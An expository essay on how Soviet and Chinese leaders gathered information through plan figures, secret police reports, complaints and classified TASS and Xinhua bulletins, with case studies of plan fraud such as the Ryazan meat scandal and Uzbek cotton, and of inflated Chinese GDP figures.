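# Internal reporting and inspection channels for leaders in Soviet and Chinese systems

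## Why one-party leaders build their own sources of information

The Soviet Union (1922–1991) and the People's Republic of China (since 1949) are the two largest states that a communist party has ruled alone. In both, the party censored the press, allowed no real opposition and kept the courts under its direction. It also went to great trouble to learn in private what newspapers, opponents and judges might otherwise have said in public. Leaders read secret news digests, sent inspectors into provinces and factories, and posted security officers in research institutes. Some of these arrangements worked tolerably well for some purposes, but others failed when millions of lives depended on them, partly because of the structure of a one-party state.

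### Party and state

A communist state has two parallel chains of command, the government and the party. The party has a committee at each level of government, from the ministries to the provinces and cities, and that committee has final authority. In China, a provincial party secretary outranks the governor and a city's party secretary outranks its mayor, as the Congressional Research Service's *China's Political System in Charts* (2021) explains. The governor always serves as a deputy secretary of the provincial party committee, so the head of the province's administration is a junior member of the body that supervises it.

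The party also operates inside institutions. Ministries and many other bodies contain a "leading party members group", which decides major questions and controls appointments. The party's discipline inspectors post teams to party and state organs, and those teams sit in on the relevant leadership meetings. At the bottom are the primary-level organizations in workplaces and neighborhoods. China had over 5.43 million of them at the end of 2025, and nearly 101.29 million party members, according to Xinhua's *CPC membership grows to over 101 million* (2026). The party's statistical communiqué, China Today's *中国共产党党内统计公报* (2026), lists about 16.7 million members as professional and technical staff in enterprises, public institutions and social organizations, more than twice the 7.4 million who work in party and government offices. A party member is therefore quite likely to be nearby when something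 goes wrong in a Chinese factory or laboratory.

The Soviet arrangement was similar. The CIA's undated study *Staffing Problems and Procedures in the Soviet Union* describes a leadership that ruled through the government bureaucracy and the professional party machine. It treats almost every job in the country, from research scientist to street sweeper, as a post on a single staff. The CIA's *Summary of Nomenklatura* condenses a book by Michael Voslensky, an émigré Soviet historian, who argued that the real government was two party bodies, the Politburo and the Secretariat. "Nomenklatura" is the Russian word for the list of posts that the party reserved the right to fill, and for the people who held them.

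That power over appointments is a major reason bad news often fails to reach leaders intact. In China, the party's Organization Department assigns personnel to positions across the party and the state, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2025). Its central office manages roughly 3,000 senior officials, including some in state-owned companies and universities, according to the Asia Society Policy Institute's *IBB Elite Politics* (2026). Officials in such a system depend on their superiors for their next post. They have no voters to appeal to, and Soviet officials had no other employer to go to. A plant director who reports a cracked pressure vessel is telling the person who decides on promotions that something has gone wrong on the director's watch. That person also has a superior, and so has the same reason to soften the report before passing it on.

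A minister who distrusts a governor's report can check it against the local newspaper, unless the press is censored. A censor who keeps news of a failed harvest out of the paper also keeps it from the minister, and eventually editors stop sending reporters to gather stories they cannot print. Fear also limits what people say in private. In *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, Gehlbach and Luo (2022) summarize the classic worry that frightened people censor themselves, and the ruler loses information needed to govern and stay in power.

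The party sees its own system differently. In its 2026 report, which Newsgd quotes, the Organization Department says the party has "unimpeded communication" at all levels. The party's five million branches and committees do make communication possible, but it is harder to know whether the people in them will pass on unwelcome news.

### The dictator's dilemma

People tell a ruler they fear what they think the ruler wants to hear. The economist Ronald Wintrobe gave this problem its usual name, the dictator's dilemma. *The Dictator's Dilemma*, a chapter of his book on the political economy of dictatorship (Wintrobe 1998), begins with the emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities that held musical contests began sending him all their prizes, and Nero concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music.

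Wintrobe wrote that the more powerful the dictator, "the more reason he or she has to be afraid", because threats make subjects hide their opinions. A ruler who gains more power to threaten therefore knows less about who is hostile.

Gehlbach and Luo later worked this out formally with two coauthors. In the model of Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, a ruler is popular with probability *p*. If the ruler is popular, the public always cheers. If not, the public still cheers with probability *q*, and *q* rises with repression. A ruler who hears cheering should therefore believe in his own popularity with probability

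*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 40%. In a mild regime where *q* is 10%, cheering raises the ruler's estimate to 87%. In a harsh regime where *q* is 90%, cheering raises the estimate only to 43%, so the ruler learns almost nothing from it.

This ruler risks either spending resources on mobilizing the security forces unnecessarily or holding back and facing a revolt that mobilization would have stopped. In the model, the problem disappears under light repression because praise is believable. Under very heavy repression, the ruler mobilizes regardless, since the forces are already paid for and nobody believes public praise. Between these extremes, rulers whose popularity was doubtful to start with have to gamble. Gehlbach and colleagues cite Nicolae Ceauşescu of Romania as a ruler who gambled and lost. In December 1989 he spoke from a balcony in Bucharest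 to a crowd that party officials had assembled. Film of the event shows his shock when the crowd jeered him, and he was dead within four days.

The same formula applies to questions other than popularity. Let *p* be the chance that a reactor is sound, and *q* the chance that its frightened engineers will call an unsound one safe. If *q* is high, a report of "safe" is nearly worthless. The model also implies that bad news is conclusive. Nobody in it jeers a popular ruler, so a single jeer proves that the ruler is unpopular. In real hierarchies, however, officials denounce their rivals, and some alarming reports are malicious. A leader therefore needs to check bad news as well as good, which is one reason to build several channels.

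The communist regimes' own archives provide the best evidence that a dictator can sometimes learn the true state of affairs. *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* has also inspired the too sweeping claim that a dictator never will, a view that *The Dictator Dilemma* (2023), a paper on how autocracies distort information, attributes to Wintrobe.

### What communist leaders knew

Martin Dimitrov, a political scientist at Tulane University, starts from the fact that single-party communist regimes have outlasted every other type of dictatorship. If their leaders could not know how much opposition they faced, these regimes should have fallen often and by surprise. In *Dictatorship and Information* (2023), which compares Bulgaria and China at length, Dimitrov argues that they found ways to ease the dilemma and could even solve it. Longevity alone is weak evidence for this, since a regime can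 survive for many other reasons. His main evidence is documents that the party, state security and the state news agencies wrote for insiders and did not expect anyone else to read. He spent some fifteen years collecting them and conducted almost 100 interviews.

In an interview with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2023), Martin Dimitrov distinguishes between information gathered through surveillance and information volunteered in complaints. Surveillance takes information from people who have not offered it, and those who suspect they are being watched will act loyal. Complaints come from people who want something, so a family that writes to the authorities for an apartment has no reason to hide that it lacks one. Officials therefore welcomed complaints, within limits, and worried when the letters stopped. In *Martin K. Dimitrov on China's Regime Resilience in Comparative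 Perspective* (2023), an interview with the China research group CACR, he describes a regional administrator in Bulgaria who saw very few complaints and remarked that either the authorities had solved everyone's problems or people no longer trusted them. He also describes a Bulgarian polling center whose surveys found 90 to 92% agreement with official policy. The staff told their superiors, who already knew, that this could not be true.

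This is a substantive answer to Wintrobe. In the model's terms, Bulgarian officials understood that *q* was high, so they discounted the cheering and looked for a signal that fear distorted less.

Dimitrov argues that the Eastern European regimes saw 1989 coming and fell because they could not act on what they knew. By the 1980s, on his account, the Bulgarian leadership had excellent information about its own unpopularity. Buying people off required economic growth, and growth was slowing. Selective repression required a public that was still moderately afraid, and fear had faded so far that only mass repression would have worked, which the regime lacked the capacity to carry out.

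Ceauşescu is an obvious difficulty for extending this account to other countries. The film of him looking startled is weaker evidence than an archive, but Dimitrov's deepest archival work concerns Bulgaria, and the two accounts may both be right. A security service can know that the public hates the leader while the leader does not, if nobody tells him. Dimitrov himself reports that neither Bulgaria nor China managed to recruit enough informants, or attract enough complaints, among their ethnic and religious minorities. He told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that the Chinese government should have known what people wanted long before it abruptly abandoned its zero-COVID policy after the street protests of 2022, but without archives he would not say exactly what had happened.

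The larger limit is that Dimitrov's evidence mainly concerns popular discontent, meaning who is angry, about what, and how many of them there are. Detecting a weak dam or a badly designed reactor is a different problem. Angry people know they are angry, and there are usually many of them, but only a few engineers may be able to see that a dam is weak. The people living below it will not write a letter about it. The engineers may also have signed the drawings, in which case reporting the fault would mean admitting their own mistake.

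A regime that tracks grievances well may still fail to find its own technical errors. Dimitrov told CACR that officials who tracked discontent learned to look for trends and set aside isolated rumors, because they did not know what to do with them. That is sensible for judging whether workers are restless, but an isolated report may be the only warning of a technical problem. Leaders also have a strong motive to hear about unrest, because it threatens them, and less motive to hear about flaws in projects they have championed, because those flaws reflect on their own judgment.

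### Internal channels and the warning chain

An internal channel is any route by which information reaches leaders, without being published, through bodies that the party or state controls. Examples include secret police reports and letters of complaint. Outside scrutiny is examination by people whom those running a program do not control and who can publish what they find. Free newspapers, independent scientists, courts and foreign inspectors can all provide it. The two differ in who can end an examiner's career and who can read the findings, but not necessarily in expertise, since the same physicist might serve in either.

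Whichever route it takes, a warning has to pass five steps before it does any good:

1. Someone notices the danger.
2. That person reports it.
3. The report reaches somebody with the power to respond.
4. The powerful person believes it.
5. The powerful person acts.

Suppose a cleaner at a school smells gas near the boiler. She tells the caretaker, who tells the head teacher, the only person who can close the building. The head teacher has to believe the report, even though the boiler passed its inspection last month, and then send six hundred pupils home on the day of an exam. If any of these steps fails, the pupils stay in the building.

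Warnings can often fail to get through even when each step is fairly reliable. If each of the five steps independently succeeds 90% of the time, a warning gets through about 59% of the time. At 80%, the figure is 33%. A failure at one step can also cancel out an improvement at another. Wintrobe's dilemma is chiefly a failure at the second step, where fear keeps people quiet. Bulgaria, as Dimitrov describes it, succeeded at the first four steps and failed at the fifth.

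Outsiders can make a problem harder to hide or ignore in some places. A parent who smells gas at a school can call the gas company or the local paper without the caretaker's cooperation. Once the paper prints the story, the head cannot easily pretend not to have heard it. But outsiders are poorly placed to notice problems where they cannot get in, such as at a weapons plant or in a secret AI program, and there the people who report through an internal channel may be the only ones able to see what is wrong.

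Soviet and Chinese leaders had many such channels. The most ordinary were the production figures that farms and factories sent to planners. Closed bulletins, classified digests distributed to officials by rank, carried news that the public papers left out. Electronic systems in China now send disease reports and pollution readings directly to the center, bypassing local officials who might want to withhold them. Soviet control bodies, from Rabkrin in the 1920s to the later People's Control Committee, checked how officials and managers carried out their orders. China's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection (CCDI) investigates party members, while central inspection tours send temporary teams from Beijing to examine the leaders of a province, ministry, state company or university. First Departments, the secrecy and security offices inside Soviet institutes and plants, answered in practice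 to state security. Party committees and state security give Beijing a presence inside Chinese companies and laboratories. Military representatives, officers stationed in defense plants, accepted or rejected what the plants made. Closed scientific review let leaders consult experts on technical questions without making the answers public.

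## How plan targets produced false figures

Soviet and Chinese leaders used production figures from farms and factories to decide where to send steel and grain. They also used them to decide whom to promote and pay, so everyone who handled the figures had a reason to make them look better.

Soviet planners set output quotas for ministries and regions, which divided them among factories and farms. A director who fell one percentage point short of the monthly quota lost a bonus that was usually 20 to 50% of basic salary, as the economic historian Mark Harrison reports in *Forging Success* (2010), a study of accounting fraud that draws on once-secret archives. Many directors covered the shortfall by reporting output that didn't exist, which Russians called *pripiski*, or "add-ons".

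### The arithmetic of a bonus

Harrison's *Pripiski (plan fraud)* (2016) gives the example of a steel plant with a quota of 100 tons that reports 100 and delivers 70. Suppose its director earns 1,000 rubles a month and receives a 300-ruble bonus only for reaching 100% of the plan. The director would be tempted to report the full 100 tons, because reporting 70 would mean losing the bonus.

Suppose the plan target is 100 tons, and a director who reports 100 gets a 300-ruble bonus whatever the plant has made. An honest report of 70 tons, or even 99, earns no bonus. A director whose plant made 99 tons can therefore gain 300 rubles by inventing one more. If the ministry instead paid 3 rubles for every ton reported, inventing that ton would gain the director only 3 rubles.

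The director also has to consider the risk. If inspectors catch the lie with probability *d*, and the penalty is equivalent to losing *F* rubles, lying pays on average when

(1 − *d*) × 300 > *d* × *F*.

With a 10% chance of detection, it would take a penalty above 2,700 rubles, or nine months' bonuses, to deter a director who cared only about money. But claiming much more than the planned 100 tons would be foolish, because planners tended to raise the quota of anyone who beat it. In the 16 frauds for which Harrison has the figure, the lowest claimed output was 100% of plan and the median was 100.9%.

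The director cannot do this alone. The buyer expected 100 tons, has 70, and has its own quota to meet. Its customers will soon be short of steel too. Somebody on the buyer's side has to sign for the missing 30 tons, and the plant's accountants have to keep quiet. The director's superiors in the ministry and the local party have less reason to object, because they also take credit for a fulfilled plan. Most of the people well placed to expose the lie therefore benefit from it, and the director has to make sure the buyer does too.

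### Ways of hiding the shortfall

Harrison ranks the common methods by the risk of exposure. The safest was to run down stocks that the planners did not know about. A plant with 30 tons of undeclared steel in a warehouse could use it to cover a shortfall and deliver the full 100 tons, so no customer had reason to complain. Only five of the 88 proven frauds in the party's files used this method, perhaps because it worked so well. They came to light because the managers were also breaking other rules and insiders reported it.

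A manager without hidden stocks could count unfinished work as finished. The buyer signed for goods that had not arrived, in effect lending them to the seller until the next month. In August 1943 a tank factory in Chelyabinsk, in the Urals, told Moscow that it had met its monthly plan. It did not finish the August quota until September 15 and was soon far behind on September's. The provincial party secretary knew, and told the director to catch up by October 5. The factory reported the September plan complete on October 2, and on October 6 the minister congratulated it on winning third prize in a national production contest. It did not complete the plan until October 15. The workers knew that the factory had not earned the prize and began to grumble, which probably exposed the scheme.

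Managers with no hope of catching up could lower quality instead. Buyers often accepted poor goods because they could not prove the defect or feared worse treatment next time. In the last days of 1960, Chelyabinsk's leaders accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished although they lacked floors, plaster, water and heating, and some had no roofs. In this case the residents complained loudly enough to make it a public scandal.

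The largest frauds were in farming, where farms could count the same produce toward the plan more than once, or count produce that did not exist. In November 1960, farms in the Ovruch district of Ukraine "sold" 2,000 tons of potatoes to the state at 340 rubles a ton, promising delivery in the spring. In spring there were no potatoes to deliver, so the farms bought them back on paper at the retail price of 700 rubles a ton. Both sides had met their plans, but the farms lost 720,000 rubles and workers in eastern Ukraine went without the potatoes. In another district, farms sent agents to buy dairy products in the shops of Moscow and Leningrad and then sold them to the state as their own. These schemes needed many accomplices and were especially likely to fail in a bad year, when neighboring districts were competing for the same butter.

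### Waves of cheating

Before the archives opened, Western scholars relied on censored newspapers and interviews with emigrants, and concluded that small deceptions were everywhere but large ones were rare. Harrison's evidence is 59 trials with 163 defendants, for offenses between 1943 and 1947, and 88 party investigations that found 454 people at fault between 1943 and 1962. Where the files give the size of the fraud, it averaged 25% of the plan in the trials and 22% in the party cases, far more than rounding up. But officials probably picked out serious cases to report to Moscow, so these averages are a poor guide to the size of the typical lie.

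The number of party fraud cases rose and fell sharply, with peaks during the war, in 1952 and in 1960. More cases might only mean that more inspectors were looking, so Harrison examined the average size of each fraud. A crackdown should lower the average, because investigators start to pursue smaller offenses they used to ignore. Instead, each extra case in a year went with a rise of more than 10% in the average loss. Extra vigilance by the Party Control Commission, the party's disciplinary inspectorate, is also unlikely to explain the 1960 peak, because the commission admitted in 1961 that it had received warnings about false farm figures but had neither collated them nor told the party leadership.

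In 1956 the economist Alec Nove proposed a "law of equal cheating" for Soviet statistics. If managers exaggerate output by the same proportion every year, the reported level is wrong but the growth rate is right. For example, if true output rises from 100 to 105 and managers add 10% in both years, they report 110 and 115.5, which is still growth of 5%. If the padding rises from 10% to 15%, the second figure becomes 120.75 and growth appears to be nearly 10%. Stephen Shenfield, who later studied Soviet statistics, thought that padding would rise whenever planners set harder targets.

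Archival evidence supports Shenfield over Nove, at least on the large frauds. Harrison adds that changes in economic conditions do not obviously explain the timing of the waves. He suggests that managers copied one another, because the risk looked smaller once a neighbor had got away with it. He still thinks figures for Soviet growth over decades are fairly safe from this error, because much of the cheating was constant or only counted the following month's output early. Figures for single years are less safe.

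The leadership did try harsher punishment. A secret decree of July 1946 ordered prosecutors to stop treating plan fraud leniently, and over the next few months courts convicted 242 of the 249 people they tried, sentencing four to death. The campaign had petered out by the middle of 1947. In normal times, four out of five party cases ended in a transfer to another post or something milder, and investigators considered prosecution in only one case in seven. Experienced managers were scarce, and their superiors could not easily tell whether a manager had lied for personal gain or because the plan was impossible to meet. Both *d* and *F* in the arithmetic above were usually low.

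### Meat in Ryazan

Ryazan is a farming region southeast of Moscow. At the end of 1958 its party conference pledged to deliver 75,000 tons of meat in the coming year, about one and a half times its quota. Within days an emissary arrived from Moscow with a request, purportedly from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, for 150,000 tons. Aleksei Larionov, the regional party chief, agreed. In December 1959 Ryazan announced that it had delivered the 150,000 tons, and newspapers across the country celebrated.

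*Scandal in Riazan* (Gorlizki 2013) reconstructs how the region arrived at its claim. The region's own farms produced about 60,000 tons, or 40% of the claim. Its agents bought another 39,500 tons elsewhere, some of it from shops in Moscow. A further 31,200 tons were cattle that farms had supposedly kept back for fattening, some of which did not exist. Another 16,800 tons came from sales on paper, in which cooperatives sold meat back to farms that then delivered it to the state again.

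Many people noticed the deception, but Larionov blocked attempts to investigate it. In the spring of 1959 inspectors from the Ministry of Agriculture found it on 11 state farms, and Larionov and two colleagues went to Moscow and had the investigation stopped. That October, 26,300 tons of meat were reported in ten days. A senior statistician in Moscow was suspicious and sent two officials to investigate, but Larionov demanded their recall and got it. The head of the regional KGB, the security police, asked Larionov for permission to follow up anonymous letters about one district, and Larionov refused.

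The clearest warning came in April 1960 from Aleksei Evtiukhin, who worked in a district procurement office. He wrote to Khrushchev and to the Party Control Commission, describing how the papers had circulated and asking where the meat was. The district party secretary called a meeting at which 13 speakers denounced Evtiukhin as a drunkard and a degenerate, then collected more than 60 signatures from local notables saying that he had lied. Evtiukhin backed down. Moscow also received a convincing warning about another district, where about 60 people signed a letter calling the warning slander. Averkii Aristov, the senior party official responsible, later said of the letter from the second district, "How could we not believe, when so many comrades had signed?"

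People noticed the fraud and reported it to officials with power, but the officials did not believe them. Aristov had known Larionov for years and admitted to trusting him. Believing the warnings would also have put him in the awkward position of telling Khrushchev that a triumph Khrushchev had personally promoted was false. The party secretary in Evtiukhin's district had helped to organize the sixty signatures that looked like independent confirmation.

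The truth came out in the autumn of 1960, and Larionov killed himself on September 22, on the eve of his dismissal. The campaign had left Ryazan's collective farms with almost 350 million rubles of debt. The party expelled five leading officials, but nobody went to court.

Pressure from above does not fully explain this, since other regions faced it too. Gorlizki compares Ryazan with Kirov, a similar farming region whose party chief was at least as much of a bully and was obsessed with beating Ryazan. Kirov also bought in a lot of meat, but it claimed only 3,100 tons of cattle kept back for fattening and less than 1,000 tons of sales that existed only on paper. Gorlizki argues that Larionov had protected the same district secretaries for a decade, so they trusted him enough to commit fraud for him. Kirov's chief sacked people too quickly for anyone to take that risk. A comparison of two regions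 cannot settle the matter, but it fits Harrison's view of fraud as a group activity.

Harrison also argues that the fraud did some good. To meet the target honestly, Larionov would have had to slaughter even more of the region's herds, which would have hurt consumers later. The false figures protected the farms from an absurd plan, but they also kept Khrushchev from learning that it was absurd.

### Cotton in Uzbekistan

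Soviet planners wanted six million tons of raw cotton a year from Uzbekistan in the late 1970s. Sharaf Rashidov, who led the republic's party from 1959 to 1983, depended on satisfying them, and officials from the collective farms up to the party's Central Committee helped hide the shortfall.

Estimates of the amount of nonexistent cotton reported vary widely. *Legitimation through Self-Victimization* (Cucciolla 2017) puts it at 270,000 to 340,000 tons a year and the loss to the state at almost four billion rubles between 1976 and 1983. Cucciolla gives half a million tons a year in the Hoover Institution's *Hoover Digest* (2018). A Soviet-era article about the investigator Telman Gdlian, which Seventeen Moments in Soviet History reproduces as *Up Against the "Mafia"*, describes nearly a million tons in a single year after Rashidov's death. These figures range from about one-twentieth to one-sixth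 of the target.

Moscow tolerated the arrangement under Leonid Brezhnev but stopped after Yuri Andropov, a former head of the KGB, took over in 1982 and made fighting corruption a priority. The affair eventually involved some 58,000 officials, and prosecutors charged 20,000 of them. By January 1985 ten of the republic's 13 provincial party chiefs had lost their posts. In 1989, however, a deputy prosecutor general of the Soviet Union accused Gdlian and a colleague of extorting confessions, including by torture, and Uzbek authorities worked to rehabilitate almost 3,500 prisoners. The guilt of many individuals is therefore in doubt, and the highest tonnage figure deserves some caution because it comes from the investigators' side.

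Uzbekistan's padding differed from Ryazan's mostly in how long it lasted. Larionov's scheme in Ryazan collapsed within about a year of its triumph because it claimed two and a half times the real output. If the lower estimates are right, Uzbekistan padded its figures by around 5%, and Moscow paid for the padding for most of a decade.

### Growth figures in China

In 1958, Chinese officials who were rewarded for high numbers reported wildly inflated grain yields. In the reform era, the number that mattered most for a local official's career was growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, and the people who calculated it worked, in practice, for that official. *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) explains that local statistical bureaus were formally branches of the National Bureau of Statistics in Beijing,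 but local governments paid their budgets and decided their staff's promotions.

Officials occasionally admit that figures were falsified. In January 2017 the governor of Liaoning, a northeastern province, told its legislature that local governments there had falsified their fiscal figures from 2011 to 2014. The governor had taken office after those years, which made the admission easier. The admission also lowered the baseline against which Beijing would measure the new leadership.

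China's National Bureau of Statistics knew that the figures it received were inflated and corrected for this. From the mid-2000s, the provinces' GDP figures added up to about 5% more than the national figure the bureau published. In 2007, the larger industrial firms alone reported more value added than the bureau's total for all industry. It is harder to tell whether the bureau's corrections were large enough.

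Chen and colleagues used tax data to check the Chinese statistics bureau's corrections for false output. A factory that reports false output to statisticians is unlikely to pay value-added tax on it. They therefore compared the growth in value-added tax shown in the bureau's data with the growth in revenue recorded by the tax administration, and adjusted GDP by the difference. The bureau's corrections looked about right until 2007 or 2008, but after that they were too small. They estimated that growth from 2010 to 2016 was about 1.8 percentage points a year lower than the official rate.

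Their second method used indicators that local officials would find harder to manipulate, including electricity use, rail freight, trade and satellite images of night lights. They measured how these had moved with local GDP before 2008, then used that relationship to predict GDP afterward. This method also showed that the official corrections had become too small.

Both methods can give wrong results. If tax offices became worse at collecting what firms owed, a gap would open without any fraud. If the economy moved toward services, which need less freight and power, the old relationship would understate growth. Officials can also fake revenue, as Liaoning admitted, which would make the tax method understate the exaggeration. The result is still fairly persuasive because the two methods have different weaknesses and largely agree about which provinces exaggerated most.

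Night lights also allow comparisons between countries. People light more streets, shops and factories as they grow richer, and a government cannot easily fake the light that satellites record. Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012), in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, developed the approach for countries with poor national accounts. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used it to test for false reporting, by checking whether the same increase in light goes with a larger increase in reported GDP where there is less political freedom.

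Martinez's study of 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 compares reported growth with night-time light and finds that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. In an example from the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study, true growth of 2% is reported as 2.7%. A 2018 draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?*, checks whether differences in economic structure, statistical capacity, urbanization or electrification explain the gap, and finds that none of them do. The gap also widens when governments have more reason to exaggerate, such as in years of low growth or before elections, which should not happen if autocracies simply gave off different amounts of light.

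The 35% is an average, so it doesn't prove that any particular country exaggerated its growth. Still, China's official growth averaged a little under 8% a year between 2010 and 2016, so an excess of 1.8 points means the official rate was roughly 30% too high. The two studies reached similar results using quite different main methods.

Beijing has tried to remove local officials' control over the figures. Since 2012 large firms have entered their data directly into an online system that the national bureau controls, and starting with the 2019 figures the bureau has calculated provincial GDP itself. Chen and colleagues note that local governments still found ways to skew what firms entered. Firms can also falsify data as easily as officials can, which is part of the appeal of automatic instruments such as pollution monitors. In September 2024 the national legislature revised the Statistics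 Law to toughen the treatment of falsified data. In the steel plant example, this raises *F*, but *d* is harder to raise while the firms that supply the data depend on the goodwill of local officials who want high figures.

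## Classified news bulletins for Soviet and Chinese leaders

Soviet and Chinese leaders had journalists report to them privately. Journalists had no production quotas to meet, so they had less reason than plant directors to falsify output figures. The state news agencies, TASS in the Soviet Union and Xinhua in China, gave the public newspapers good news and sent officials a separate classified service, which carried much of what the censors kept out of print.

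### How TASS sorted the news

The Soviet service drew heavily on foreign newspapers. Kniazkov's memoir, *Hack in the USSR*, describes how this worked in Washington, where he was a TASS correspondent in the 1980s. At about eleven each night, a TASS man waited in a car outside the *Washington Post*, took a copy of the next day's paper and drove back to the bureau. He clipped the important articles and faxed them to Moscow with a three- or four-page summary in Russian. Editors cut the quotations they judged anti-Soviet and put the rest in a classified bulletin, which couriers took to party headquarters, the foreign and defense ministries, the KGB and dozens of other institutions. TASS bureaus in New York, London, Paris, Bonn and Tokyo did the same.

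TASS taught recruits to decide whether the public was supposed to know about each item and, if not, which officials could. The bulletin with the largest circulation, called "A", went to mid-level government offices, research institutes and the embassies of friendly countries, so editors kept out anything even mildly critical of Soviet policy. Criticism went into a special bulletin called "AD", which only officials with the right clearance could read. It carried almost everything by Henry Kissinger and, later, interviews in which Boris Yeltsin and the leaders of the Baltic republics complained about Moscow to foreign reporters.

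Some bulletins went to even fewer people. One from February 1953, in the University of Maryland's online collection *Telegraph Agency of the Soviet Union (TASS)*, went only to Stalin and his deputy Georgy Malenkov. It covered a Voice of America broadcast on the death of Lev Mekhlis, a prominent Stalinist official. That June, during the uprising in East Germany, TASS sent top officials the transcript of a Radio Liberation broadcast urging Soviet troops there to return to their barracks.

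Rank is a poor guide to who needs a piece of information. A researcher at an ordinary institute might have made good use of a hostile American article on Soviet industry, but received only "A". The senior official who did receive the article had less time to read it and often had to return it quickly. The Bukovsky Archive's *A Phoney War* describes the stamps on thousands of pages of party files that the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky copied after the Soviet collapse. Many stamps ordered the reader to return the paper to the Central Committee within 24 hours, while others allowed three, seven or 15 days. The one-day deadline made it hard for an official to compare a report with the previous year's.

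### Reading foreigners on the Soviet economy

Soviet leaders also received Western criticism of their economy in translated books. Treml, in *Western Analysis and the Soviet Policymaking Process*, used party archives to trace a secret department of the Moscow publisher Progress that translated Western books for officials. Treml identified more than 200 titles, by authors including Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon and George Orwell. In the 1950s the translations went to a list of 464 people, and being on it became a mark of status. In January 1958 the party's propaganda department complained that the books contained anti-Soviet material, which was why they were secret, and that a significant number of people could now read them. It cut the list to about 200 people.

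A companion bulletin, *New Books Abroad*, came out 24 times a year from 1956 to 1987 and reviewed Western works in two to five pages each. Its reviewers at first called foreign authors biased or slanderous, but by the 1970s they wrote in a factual tone that open Soviet journals did not allow. The translators were particularly interested in studies of the Soviet economy published by the US Congress, many of which came from the CIA. In 1965 the economist Abel Aganbegyan, later an adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, told a closed meeting of Leningrad editors that official Soviet statistics were "absurd" and that the CIA's assessment was "absolutely accurate".

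Aganbegyan had few domestic sources to choose from. Treml examined about 25 classified volumes of Soviet statistics and found them only slightly fuller than the published ones. The industrial volumes left out the defense industries, which included civilian shipbuilding and aircraft. Researchers at Moscow's institute for the study of the United States could not get Soviet military data either, so they used Western estimates of Soviet forces.

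It is hard to tell whether this reading changed any decisions, because Central Committee officials often gave instructions by telephone, which left no record. Yuli Ol'sevich, a Soviet economist who wrote about Western research, told Treml that most senior Politburo members of the 1970s and 1980s would not have read the translations, but that their younger colleagues and staff did and passed on some of the ideas.

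Soviet leaders in effect relied on people outside their control for the first warning of a problem. Western economists could publish their findings, which the leadership then kept from the Soviet public. This could work for grain harvests and industrial growth, which foreigners could estimate from a distance, but not for a flaw inside a closed weapons plant.

### Police reports and letters

Leaders relied more on the secret police for news from inside the country. The police had summarized the public mood since the 1920s, and the Bukovsky Archive's *Anti-Soviet youth in Sverdlovsk* page lists two later examples of their reporting. In June 1968 the KGB told the Central Committee about a new underground periodical and named three dissidents distributing it. In June 1970 it reported the arrest of members of an anti-Soviet youth organization in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals.

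These reports attribute discontent to particular people, which helps leaders decide whom to arrest more than it helps them understand why people are angry. In his 2023 book, Dimitrov distinguishes channels that record discontent after it becomes public from more sophisticated ones that anticipate it. Reports of arrests belong to the first group. Citizens' letters, which newspapers and party offices summarized for leaders, could reveal a grievance earlier. The KGB also sometimes reported technical hazards, including faults at the Chernobyl nuclear plant.

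In the Bukovsky Archive's *What "They" Believed*, Bukovsky concludes after reading countless resolutions and reports that the Politburo lived in a world where nobody could separate information from propaganda. He had spent years in Soviet prisons and psychiatric hospitals and was not a neutral judge, but his conclusion has some support, because TASS manufactured opinion as well as collecting it. The CIA's *Scooping the Soviet Press* describes TASS telling its domestic bureaus which public reactions to report. In May 1960, for example, it wanted accounts of meetings denouncing American U-2 spy flights. Kniazkov recalls that his first editor took an accurate story about Ian Smith, the leader of white-ruled Rhodesia, and added an order to kill guerrilla sympathizers that Smith had never given. Both examples concern news for the public, but TASS also served the leaders, and its staff may have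 found it hard to drop these habits when writing for them.

Poland gave its closed bulletins more freedom, and the leaders who read them did not decide what went into them. In *The Media and Intra-Elite Communication in Poland*, a 1980 RAND study, Curry found that the bulletins reprinted articles censors had removed from Polish newspapers. This let officials read domestic journalism that the public could not, which is also the main idea behind the Chinese system.

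### The rules for Xinhua's reporters

Chinese internal reports are called *neican*, short for "internal reference". The most important early series was Xinhua's *Neibu cankao*. In July 1953 the Central Committee gave the agency's reporters a set of rules for writing it, which Schoenhals (1985), in *Elite Information in China*, found in a restricted collection of party documents. The rules listed six subjects:

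- how party policies were working in different places, and especially what was going wrong
- what people of different social classes thought about politics, their own difficulties and the authorities
- problems in the party's dealings with groups outside it
- experiments that were not yet ready for publication
- natural disasters and counterrevolutionary activity
- any other important matter unsuitable for open reporting

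Reporters were to give only facts, without opinions or demands for action. This discouraged propaganda and lobbying, but it would also have made technical warnings harder to understand. Any official can see why a riot matters, but a report of the width of a crack in a dam is useful only if someone explains what the crack means.

The rules also addressed conflicts between reporters and the local officials they reported on. Xinhua's reporters answered to the head office in Beijing. They could send it reports on party committees below the level of a prefecture, a unit between the county and the province, without showing them to anyone first. If a report criticized a provincial or municipal committee, the reporter had to show it to a responsible person there before sending it. The reporter could still send the report with the committee's objection attached. The committee had no formal veto, a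 protection for reporters that China's local statisticians lacked.

One dispatch from the late 1970s, for example, described crowds of up to a thousand people in Ningxia, in northwest China, burning incense and asking the gods for medicine. One evening 28 trucks brought workers and residents from neighboring places to join in. The party disapproved of superstition, but the report's editors attributed the revival to a shortage of doctors and clinics, which made the report useful as information about health care.

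*Eyes Only* (Dimitrov 2025) lists the Chinese classification grades in ascending order as *neibu* (internal), *mimi* (confidential), *jimi* (secret) and *juemi* (top secret), with fewer readers at each level. Top-secret papers generally go to the Politburo and the provincial party secretaries. *Neibu cankao* was secret, and originally went to members of the Central Committee and of the provincial party standing committees. Schoenhals estimated that by the 1980s it appeared twice a day and had between 1,000 and 2,000 readers.

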